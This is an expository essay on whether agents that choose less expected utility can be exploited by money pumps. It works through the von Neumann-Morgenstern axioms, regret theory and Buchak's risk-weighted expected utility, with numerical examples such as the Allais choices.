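# Choosing Less Expected Utility: Can an Adversary Exploit It?

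## What it means to choose less expected utility, and what counts as exploitation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Its standard doctrine, expected utility theory, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and took its modern form in 1944, in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theory starts from final outcomes: descriptions of how things turn out, complete in every respect the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A ticket that pays £1,000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing is a prospect, and so is a certain £100. Give every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and write p(x) for its probability in the prospect X. The expected utility of X is then

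EU(X) = Σ p(x) · u(x),

summed over the outcomes, and the advice is to take the available prospect for which this sum is largest.

Plenty of people don't always choose the option with the highest expectation, and decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't require it. An agent may give extra weight to the worst case, the spread of the outcomes or the odds of a disaster, and so sometimes take an option with a lower expectation. The best-known argument against this is that an adversary could profit from it by making a series of offers that leads the agent, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. Whether the argument works depends first on whether the expectation is of money, of utility on a scale fixed without reference to gambles, or of the utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern derive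 from the agent's own preferences.

### Less money, more utility

Suppose someone can repeatedly bet their whole wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth after one toss is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 times the starting sum, so an agent who maximizes expected money accepts every time. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) follows this gambler over many tosses. Heads and tails come up about equally often, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth almost surely approaches zero. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the gambler has about half a percent of the original sum left. Expected wealth after a hundred tosses is about 131 times that sum, but nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky runs.

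If the gambler's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, the expected change in utility from one toss is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, so the gambler refuses. This corresponds to the long-run growth factor of about 0.95 per toss, which *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) contrasts with the expected factor of 1.05. An agent who can choose the stake and picks the one that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth is following the Kelly criterion. For this coin, the best stake is a quarter of the agent's wealth, and staking more than half is worse than not betting.

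This gambler turns down expected money but still maximises expected utility. There is some dispute about why the logarithm is the right utility function. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) want to do without utility functions and value a gamble by the growth of wealth over time. Their method gives a logarithmic function of wealth when gains and losses multiply, and a linear one when they add. But *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) maps this account onto expected utility theory. When gains and losses multiply, an agent who maximises growth makes the same choices as one who maximises expected logarithmic utility. An adversary who sees only their choices can't tell the two agents apart, and can't exploit one any more than the other.

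### A scale fixed beforehand

Economists usually explain all caution about money by saying that each extra pound adds less utility than the last. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the standard example: an agent takes a certain £100 over a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. If the utilities of £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the certain £100 has 1. The chapter objects, with some justification, that this is an odd account of caution, because how much an extra pound matters to someone who already has many differs from how they feel about risk. An agent might value every pound equally and still avoid gambles.

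Anyone who finds that complaint intelligible thinks of utility as something that exists before any gambling starts, such as the strength of a desire or how good an outcome is for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the view that utility is a real quantity of this sort psychological realism, and lists the French economist Maurice Allais as an adherent. Allais proposed in 1953 that people value a gamble at its expected utility plus a term for its riskiness, based on the standard deviation and skewness. On a scale like his, an agent can knowingly choose less expected utility. For example, it might take an outcome worth 10 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 24, which has an expectation of 12.

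This choice alone does not expose the agent to exploitation. The agent may be maximising the expected square root of the units, which is about 3.16 for the sure thing and 2.45 for the gamble. In that case it has chosen the option with fewer expected units but a higher expected square root. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* attributes much confusion to the use of the word "utility" for both functions. When people are told that rational agents maximise expected utility, they take it to mean that a gamble is worth the average of how much one values its possible results, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish.

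The distances on the utility scale must also mean something, because an average of numbers that only record a ranking is worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. The usual way to give the distances a meaning is through choices between gambles, which would defeat the purpose here. The entry also mentions a 1936 construction by Alt that doesn't rely on such choices.

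### Utility derived from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, and pX + (1−p)Z is the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Their theorem needs four axioms, which exist in slightly different versions.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
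| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, likes X at least as well as Z | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing both prospects with the same third one, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them as it was | For 0 < p < 1: X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z |
| Continuity | If Y lies strictly between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

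All of these are easy to violate. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), the fullest recent defence of the view that rationality requires all four, gives an everyday example of violating each. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent between them, violates Completeness. Someone who cares only about the taste of their coffee, and can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one, violates Transitivity. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but wouldn't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second, violates Continuity.

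His case against Independence involves an agent that prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. It also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now it may end up with nothing either way. Each prospect in the second pair is a two-thirds chance of the corresponding prospect in the first pair and a one-third chance of nothing. Independence requires the agent's preference to stay the same when both prospects are mixed in this way, but it reverses.

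By the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on final outcomes such that the agent likes X at least as well as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any a > 0 and any b.

Utilities can be derived from preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then find the lottery between those two that the traveller likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4.

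An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore cannot prefer an option with lower expected utility, because u is constructed so that whenever the agent prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility. The agent could still choose the lower one by mistake, against its own preference, but an adversary who waits for mistakes isn't exploiting a decision rule. If the agent's preferences violate an axiom, no such utility function exists, so the agent can't fail to maximize it. The question about exploitation must then be about agents whose preferences violate the axioms, and the theorem can't settle it because it assumes the axioms hold.

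The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a rule on which an agent weights each gain in utility by a transformed probability of doing at least that well. The rule has its own representation theorem, which replaces the condition corresponding to Independence with weaker ones. The theorem yields a utility function and a second function for the agent's attitude to risk. Measured by that utility function, agents who follow the rule can turn down options with higher expected utility, because they violate Independence.

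### Using more than the average

An agent can care about more than the average payoff and still maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent's only aim is to end up with at least £1,000, so it ranks prospects by the probability of getting there. Let u be 1 for any sum of £1,000 or more and 0 for any smaller sum. The expected value of u is exactly that probability, and the agent satisfies all four axioms. Or suppose an investor's utility for wealth w is w − cw², where c is a small positive constant and sums are small enough that more money is still better. Expected utility is then the mean minus c times the sum of the variance and the squared mean, so the investor marks each prospect down for its spread while still maximising expected utility.

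What these agents have in common with the logarithmic gambler is that for each of them the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts:

EU(pX + (1−p)Z) = p·EU(X) + (1−p)·EU(Z).

Mixing in Z scales down both sides of a comparison by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the order can't change, as Independence requires. An agent that ranks prospects by their worst outcome alone prefers a certain £10 to an even chance of £0 or £100. If each is mixed half and half with a certain £0, the worst outcome is £0 in both, so the agent becomes indifferent. This agent therefore violates Independence and the investor doesn't, although the agent uses far less information about the distribution.

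*On The Independence Axiom* argues that growth-maximisers like those of Peters and Gell-Mann violate Independence, because the function whose expectation they maximise changes with the dynamics. That may be right about an agent that moves between settings where gains multiply and settings where they add. But if the setting stays the same, expected log wealth ranks every prospect and the axiom holds.

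Whether a choice breaks an axiom also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utilities can fit her preference, since the expected utility of the coin toss must lie between those of the two gifts or equal both. The conflict disappears if the outcomes also record that Ben got the treat by a fair procedure. But if outcomes can always be split further, the axioms rule out no pattern of choice. Gustafsson restricts the splitting by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The formal test therefore needs a prior view about what it is reasonable to care about, and no axiom supplies that view.

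### What the adversary gets

"Losing to an adversary" could mean at least four things, and a money pump is supposed to cause only one of them.

A money pump leaves the agent with a sure loss. A souring of a prospect is a version that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, having a concert ticket and one pound less is a souring of having the same ticket. On Gustafsson's definition, an agent falls to a money pump if it knew in advance what offers were coming and still ended up with a souring of something it could have kept by refusing them all. The loss needn't be money, and its size doesn't matter.

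*Why MEU?* describes the fault more broadly, as following a dominated strategy, which is one that does no better than some other available strategy in any state of the world and worse in at least one. Suppose an agent starts with an apple and pays a penny for an orange, when by a different series of choices it could have had the orange for nothing. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, but the adversary had to give up an orange to earn a penny, and the agent may well prefer an orange minus a penny to the apple it started with. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation, and the narrower standard seems right if the question is whether anyone can take money from the agent.

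An expected loss is different again, and cautious agents often incur one. Suppose the logarithmic gambler has £1,000 and is already committed to the coin bet. To that gambler, the bet is worth about £949 for certain (the square root of 1,500 × 600). A wealthier buyer can pay that price and make £101 on average, but loses £349 if the coin lands tails. The gambler, meanwhile, has got rid of a risk on terms the gambler prefers to keeping it. Insurers make their money from such trades, and few people think their customers irrational for accepting them. A one-sided variant comes much closer to a money pump. If an agent will swap a prospect for a lottery between that prospect and a worse version of it, the adversary has some chance of gaining and no chance of losing. Gustafsson allows this probabilistic kind of exploitation as a fallback, for agents who care only about things that come in indivisible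 units.

An agent can also miss a sure gain. Gustafsson describes an adversary who offers more and more money in an endless series. The agent can keep the winnings at any point by refusing the next offer, but an agent who accepts every offer must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever the agent stops, accepting one more offer would have brought in more. So every agent who likes money passes up a sure gain, including one who maximises expected utility, and Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain can't by itself be a sign of irrationality. An argument that treated missed gains like sure losses would count equally against expected utility theory and its rivals, though the distinction may seem thin, since a pound missed would have bought as much as a pound lost.

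Finally, anyone can lose to someone who is better informed. Suppose a bet costs 40p and pays £1 if a coin lands heads. An agent who thinks the coin is fair expects to gain 10p and should buy. If the seller knows that the coin has two tails, the agent loses 40p every time, even though there is nothing wrong with its preferences.

This is why the standard test tells the agent the whole series of offers beforehand. If the adversary could rely on something the agent doesn't know, a loss would show ignorance, which no way of ranking prospects protects against. The condition also makes exploitation harder, since an agent that sees the last offer coming can take it into account when it answers the first. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant throughout, so that a change of mind can't explain the loss. He thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on its luck in never meeting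 such an adversary, though he doesn't claim that they are common. The money pump is therefore a test of how preferences fit together and a poor guide to how much anyone is likely to lose.

### Choosing over time

A money pump takes several steps, so what happens to an agent also depends on how it deals with future choices. Decision theorists draw the situation as a tree. The agent chooses which branch to follow at some points, and chance determines it at others. Each branch ends in a prospect or a final outcome.

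A small decision tree shows the possibilities. At 10 p.m., a reader can go to sleep or start a novel, and after one chapter can stop or read until 3 a.m. At 10 p.m., the reader most wants to read one chapter, would next prefer to read none, and least wants to read until 3 a.m. But the reader knows that, by the end of the first chapter, they will prefer reading on to stopping.

A myopic agent judges each choice as if it were the last. It opens the book because reading one chapter is better than reading none. At the end of the chapter it chooses again, and it is still reading at three. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end of the tree, a method called backward induction. It predicts that if it opens the book it will go on after the first chapter and read until three, so it goes to sleep. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start, which is to read one chapter and stop,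 and keeps to it even though it would otherwise go on reading. Only the resolute agent gets what all three wanted most at ten o'clock. Whether it is rational, or even possible, to keep to a plan in this way has long been controversial.

The reader's preferences change during the evening, but myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents can choose differently even when preferences stay fixed, as they do in the trees that money-pump arguments use. The agent described earlier prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million. Suppose it first faces a draw that leaves it with nothing one time in three and otherwise lets it choose between those two prizes. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives it a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and planning to take the million gives it a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so it prefers the plan to gamble. After the draw, if it can still choose,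 it prefers the million. A myopic or sophisticated agent with these preferences takes the million, and a resolute one gambles.

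## How a money pump works against cyclic preferences, and what foresight changes

The oldest money pump targets agents with cyclic preferences, and it works against a myopic agent but not a sophisticated one. Gustafsson's version involves a university dean in 1955, the year Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher title costs only $500 in salary, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

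The dean offers the candidate C in exchange for A, and the candidate pays him $20 to make the trade. The dean then offers B in exchange for C for another $20, and finally A in exchange for B for $20 more. The candidate has the full professorship again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can start another round.

The candidate's preferences must be strong enough for each swap to be worth $20. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who rationally prefers one prospect to another would give up something to get it, however little. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to pay. Charging for the last swap alone would be enough to leave the candidate with a souring of A.

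### Looking ahead

Now suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make only these three offers, and that a refusal ends the dealings. A sophisticated candidate starts by considering the last offer.

- At the third offer, the candidate would hold B and be $40 poorer. They would pay another $20 for A, and so finish with A, $60 poorer.
- At the second offer, the candidate would hold C and be $20 poorer. Accepting would lead through the third offer to A, $60 poorer. They prefer to keep C, so they would refuse.
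- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, $20 poorer, and refusing leaves the candidate with A. They accept.

The candidate trades once and leaves with the assistant professorship. They have paid $20, but for a contract that they prefer to the old one and couldn't have had for free. A longer series doesn't help the dean, as long as he fixes the number of offers and the candidate knows that number. The candidate would accept the last offer, refuse the one before it, accept the one before that, and so on. So they trade once if the number is odd and never if it is even.

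Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His adversary makes three offers in all and repeats any swap the agent refuses. Suppose only the swap from B back to A carries a fee. The agent will accept the third offer whatever it is, because every swap leads to something it prefers. If it accepted the first offer, it would hold C at the second. It would then end with A minus the fee if it accepted and B if it refused, so it would accept. If it refused the first offer, it would still hold A at the second. It would then end with B if it accepted and C if it refused, so it would accept here too. The first offer is therefore a choice between ending with A minus the fee and ending with B. The agent prefers A minus the fee, so it makes all three swaps and ends with what it had at the start, minus the fee.

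This argument depends on what the agent would do after refusing the first offer, yet it concludes that refusing is irrational. Critics of backward induction, such as the game theorist Ken Binmore, object that someone who has already chosen irrationally may do so again, or may stop trusting their own judgement. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will make a mistake and end up with C, and that if it refuses, it will end up with B. It should then refuse, so it would make the predicted mistake only after choosing irrationally. The theory of rational choice doesn't rule out that prediction.

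### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the dealings once the agent accepts one. They call this the Upfront Money Pump. With the dean's contracts, the candidate holds A and faces the offers below, which are easiest to follow from the bottom row up.

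| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A, $20 poorer | Will take B at the second offer | Pays |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | Will take C at the third offer | Would take B |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Would take C |

At the second offer the candidate would swap A for B, despite preferring A, because they know that if they kept A, they would then swap it for C. So at the first offer they pay $20 to avoid ending up with B. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, and the dean gives up nothing. Foresight saved the candidate from the standard pump, but here it is the reason they pay. A myopic candidate would refuse to pay $20 for nothing, refuse to swap A for B, and then swap A for C at no charge.

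Every choice that backward induction recommends in this pump ends the dealings, so the argument doesn't depend on what the candidate would do after a mistake. We need only assume that the candidate stays rational, and trusts that they will, at points they can reach by rational choices. Suppose, for contradiction, that refusing the first offer is rational. Then the candidate is still rational at the second offer. If refusing that one were rational too, they would expect to take C at the third. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and they would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, which they like less than A minus $20, so refusing it can't be rational either.

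The same trick works on a cycle of any length, and the payment can be very large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an adversary who prepares about a hundred million offers. The last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. If one more cent never outweighs the preference between neighbouring contracts, the agent would take any offer rather than wait for the next. It therefore accepts the first offer, the only one the adversary has to make, and pays over a million dollars for what it already had.

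That condition is hard to meet. A candidate choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000 would probably stop preferring titles to money long before losing a million dollars, and once their preferences are no longer cyclic, the pump stops working. But Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how much the candidate loses.

Given what the candidate expects to do later, paying the $20 is sensible. Some philosophers conclude that paying shows no irrationality, because the candidate can't now make their later self refuse. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is reasonable but blames the preferences that make keeping A impossible. A resolute candidate would plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan.

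In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different escape, which he calls self-regulation. The agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full list of available plans. It wouldn't pick A minus $20 when A is on the list, so it turns down the first offer. Gustafsson thinks the proof by contradiction still shows this refusal to be irrational, but he also gives a pump that works against self-regulating agents. Suppose a fair draw will give the candidate A, B or C, and each preference in the cycle is worth more than $40. Before the draw, the dean offers to go away for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then, for $40, offers C to a holder of A, A to a holder of B, or B to a holder of C. The candidate would accept any of these trades, but A, B and C would remain equally likely, so refusing at the start amounts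 to paying $40 for the same lottery. The candidate wouldn't have picked either result from the full list, because the lottery without a fee is better than both. Self-regulation therefore can't rule out paying the dean at the start, and the candidate pays the $20.

### Which rules can cycle

None of this applies to an agent who gives every prospect a single number and prefers the higher one. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so the agent's preferences can't be cyclic. This holds however the number is calculated, whether it is the worst outcome, the mean minus a penalty for spread, or Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Agents who violate Independence can rank prospects this way, so an adversary must use a different pump to take their money.

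The number must belong to the prospect itself, though, and not depend on what else is available. Rules that compare options in pairs needn't meet this condition. The best known is regret theory, which Bell and, independently, Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982. Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, set out the basic version. The agent compares two options state by state and prefers X to Y when

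Σ pᵢ · ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) > 0,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and xᵢ and yᵢ are what X and Y pay in that state. The function ψ is positive when the agent is glad to have chosen X and negative when it regrets it. Swapping x and y changes only its sign. The theory usually assumes that big differences count disproportionately, so that ψ(8, 0) is more than ψ(8, 4) and ψ(4, 0) together.

Suppose ψ is the squared difference, with a minus sign for regret, and a draw from three equally likely balls decides what each of three tickets pays.

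| Ball | Ticket X | Ticket Y | Ticket Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £8 | £0 | £4 |
| White | £4 | £8 | £0 |
| Blue | £0 | £4 | £8 |

Compared with Y, ticket X pays £8 more on red and £4 less on white and on blue. Squaring each difference and keeping its sign gives 64, −16 and −16, which add up to 32, so the agent prefers X to Y. Y differs from Z, and Z from X, by the same amounts on different colours, so the agent also prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

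In the upfront pump, an agent holding X can pay 50p to be left alone, or be offered Y and then Z. It knows it would take Z at the last offer if it still held X. Since it prefers Y to Z, it would accept Y first, so its choice now is between X minus 50p and Y. The squared differences in payoff favour X minus 50p (7.5² − 4.5² − 4.5² = 15.75), so it pays. It would pay up to about 97p, nearly a quarter of the ticket's average value of £4.

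All three tickets give a one-in-three chance of each of £0, £4 and £8, so they are the same prospect. An agent that ranks tickets only by their prospects is indifferent between them, and so is a regret-driven agent if each ticket has its own draw. The cycle comes from comparing what the tickets pay on the same ball. An agent that prefers whichever of two tickets is more likely to pay more also cycles, but in the opposite direction. It prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y, because the preferred ticket in each pair pays more on two balls out of three.

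Cycles also arise without the squares. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, argue that preferences based on regret must be intransitive unless they agree with expected utility, and their later paper states this for complete preferences. When the agent weights regret by probability, as in the formula above, one cycle produces others close to any gamble. An adversary could build them by attaching a small chance of the three tickets to something the agent already holds. But Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that people cycle when a lot is at stake. The experiments used small sums, and the difference between £8 and nothing may feel much larger than two steps of £4, while £4,000 is already a lot of money to gain or lose.

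In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to choices among more than two actions and argue that an agent who follows it won't keep cycling until it is bankrupt. But the upfront pump takes only one payment, so it doesn't need an endless cycle. Whether the agent makes that payment depends on whether it compares only the two results it foresees or also minds having paid for a ticket it could have kept.

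### Describing the outcomes more finely

An agent might prefer A minus $20 to B, but prefer B to "A minus $20, when I could have kept A for free". If the latter counts as a separate outcome from plain A minus $20, the agent can refuse to pay at the first offer without going against its preferences. The forum essay *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the related point that the pump assumes an agent's past trades don't affect whether it wants the next one.

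Gustafsson first replies with his limit on splitting outcomes, which allows a split only where an agent may rationally care about the difference. Some splits pass this test. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, recounts John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing mountains, but not when he could be visiting Rome. On Gustafsson's account, "home" covers two outcomes because Maurice may rationally care about being a coward. The availability of a different trip would not justify the split by itself, because it gives him no reason to care.

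The agent who minds paying for A needs a reason of this sort, and Gustafsson thinks there isn't one. By the last trade of the standard pump, the chance to keep A for free is gone whatever the agent does, so it is a sunk cost. The upfront pump is harder for him to explain, because at its first offer the agent still holds A and has lost nothing. He answers that once the agent has refused to pay, nobody can pump it any more, so its ordinary preferences apply and it will take B at the second offer. Since the agent was never going to keep A for free, he argues, it should treat A as already lost.

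This second reply is less convincing. The agent would give up A only because of the preferences that Gustafsson is trying to show are irrational, and someone could reasonably resent paying for that. He accepts that he is restricting what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't do. Levy denies that the pump shows irrationality at all, partly because preferences between pairs of options needn't settle what an agent chooses when all three are available, so Maurice can happily choose Rome from the full list.

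Even if Gustafsson is right that the dislike of being pumped is irrational, it still protects the agent's money. A candidate who feels it strongly enough refuses the dean's first offer and takes B at the second. Leaving aside that dislike, they prefer A minus $20 to B, but the dean has given up an associate professorship and made no money.

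## The money pump against rules that weigh the whole distribution

If an agent gives every prospect a single number, its preferences can't cycle, so an adversary has to make one offer before a random draw and another after it. The draw changes what the agent holds, and an agent that violates Independence may then want a trade that it would have paid beforehand to rule out. The clearest case is an agent that follows risk-weighted expected utility.

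### Weighing gains by their rank

The rule starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. List the outcomes of a prospect from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₖ. Then

EU = u₁ + Σ P(at least uⱼ) · (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs from the second outcome to the last. The agent is sure of the lowest utility, and each further step up counts in proportion to the probability of getting at least that far. Risk-weighted expected utility keeps the steps but transforms the probabilities:

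REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uⱼ)) · (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁).

The function r goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the two formulas agree. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain, so the agent is cautious. If r(p) = √p, an even chance counts for about 71% of the gain, so the agent is an optimist.

The economist John Quiggin published a theory of this form in 1982. Buchak (2017) places her theory in the same rank-dependent family, which also includes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory. The family is called rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the rule uses the probability of getting something strictly better as well as the probability of the outcome itself.

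Economists have used such theories mainly to describe how people choose, but Buchak thinks it can be rational to choose this way. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. The usual explanation for such a choice is that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

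The wrong reason leads to wrong predictions about larger sums. Buchak cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility and each extra dollar adds less than the last, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. By contrast, an agent that values every dollar equally and has r(½) = 0.47 turns down the small bet but accepts the larger one if the possible gain exceeds about $1,130. Rabin himself suspected that people refuse the small bet partly because they hate losses, so his theorem is evidence against the usual explanation but doesn't favour Buchak's in particular.

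Buchak's main argument is that choosing means to one's ends takes more than judging how much one values each end and how likely each action is to bring it about. An agent must also decide how far to give up security for the chance of something better. Two people could value money in the same way and agree on all the probabilities, yet differ over whether a small chance of a fortune is a better way to pursue it than a large chance of a moderate sum. Expected utility theory requires everyone to rank the options by their average utility. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose, but denies that it is the only one.

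### The Allais choices

From here on, the agent's utility is the square root of its final wealth in millions of dollars, and r(p) = p². Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered balls. The agent first chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble, and then, in a separate problem, between two tickets that usually pay nothing.

| | Sure million | Gamble | 11% ticket | 10% ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
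| Ball 1 | $1M | $0 | $1M | $0 |
| Balls 2–11 | $1M | $5M | $1M | $5M |
| Balls 12–100 | $1M | $1M | $0 | $0 |
| Expected utility | 1.000 | 1.114 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

The gamble gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million, and 0.99² is 0.980. The 10% chance of going on from there to $5 million has a weight of only 0.01, and the step is worth √5 − 1, or 1.236, so it adds 0.012. The total is 0.992, and the agent takes the sure million, although it knows that the gamble has the higher expected utility. The 1% risk of ending up with nothing takes off about 0.020, which is more than the bigger prize adds. (An agent that ignored chances as small as 1% would take the gamble.)

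With the tickets, the agent makes the opposite choice. It will probably win nothing with either, and the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance counts for 0.0021, far less than the difference between the prizes. Allais described this pair of choices in 1953, and many people make both choices.

No utility function can make both choices maximise expected utility. In each problem, the two options pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so those balls cancel out. Both problems then reduce to the same comparison, between $1 million on all of balls 1 to 11 and $5 million on ten of them. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, though not in what he calls the natural way. This requires describing outcomes more finely, and if that is legitimate, an Allais chooser may not violate Independence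 at all. Gustafsson's limit on splitting outcomes, which he used to defend the money pump against cyclic preferences, is meant to rule out this finer description.

### Paying to be rid of an offer

Suppose the agent already owns the sure million. An adversary tells it that he will draw a ball. If the number is 11 or lower, he will offer to swap the agent's $1 million for a gamble that pays $5 million on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1. He will make no offer if the number is higher, or if the agent pays him now.

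The agent works backwards. Once it knows that the ball is one of the first eleven, the swap gives it a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent values this at (10/11)² × √5 = 1.848, compared with 1 for the $1 million, so it would accept. So if it doesn't pay, it will get $5 million on balls 2 to 11, nothing on ball 1 and $1 million on the rest. That is the gamble in the table, worth 0.992. A certain $985,000 has the same value, because its square root in millions is also about 0.992. The agent will therefore pay up to about $15,000 to remove the offer, even though it could decline it.

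The agent would have kept the whole million, whichever ball was drawn, by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap. An agent that could hold itself to this plan would escape the money pump, but a sophisticated agent knows that it will later want the swap. It pays because it foresees this, like the candidate who paid the dean $20. A myopic agent would refuse to pay because it would see nothing to gain, and would then take the swap if the adversary offered it.

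This is a case of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump, in which an agent prefers A to B but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery between A and C. The agent starts with the lottery between B and C. If it refuses to pay and the draw gives it B, it can then swap B for A. Here A is the 10/11 chance of $5 million, and B and C are both $1 million.

Gustafsson's argument needs surprisingly few assumptions. As in the upfront pump, the agent must work backwards, and its preferences must be strong enough that a small fee doesn't reverse them. Which options it may rationally choose at any point must also depend only on what can still happen. The argument doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive, or anything about what the agent would do after a mistake.

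But the version of Independence that this argument supports is too weak to give expected utility theory, even with the other three axioms. It rules out reversing a preference when a third prospect is mixed in, but it allows the preference to become indifference, as it does for the agent that looks only at the worst outcome. To exclude such cases, Gustafsson adds Completeness, Transitivity and a principle of stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer a lottery to one that is identical except that one prize is worse. The worst-case agent violates that principle too. It is indifferent between an even chance of £10 and an even chance of £9, because it may get nothing either way. Gustafsson therefore rules out this agent by assuming the principle, whereas an agent with r(p) = p² satisfies the principle and does pay in the money pump.

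The adversary's threat is odd, because the swap he threatens to offer would make the agent $390,000 richer on average, counting the 89% of draws in which he never offers it. Any swap that this agent would accept in exchange for a sure sum would also make it richer on average, because its utility function and its weighting of probabilities both make it averse to risk. If the agent refused to give in to the threat, the adversary would expect to lose money.

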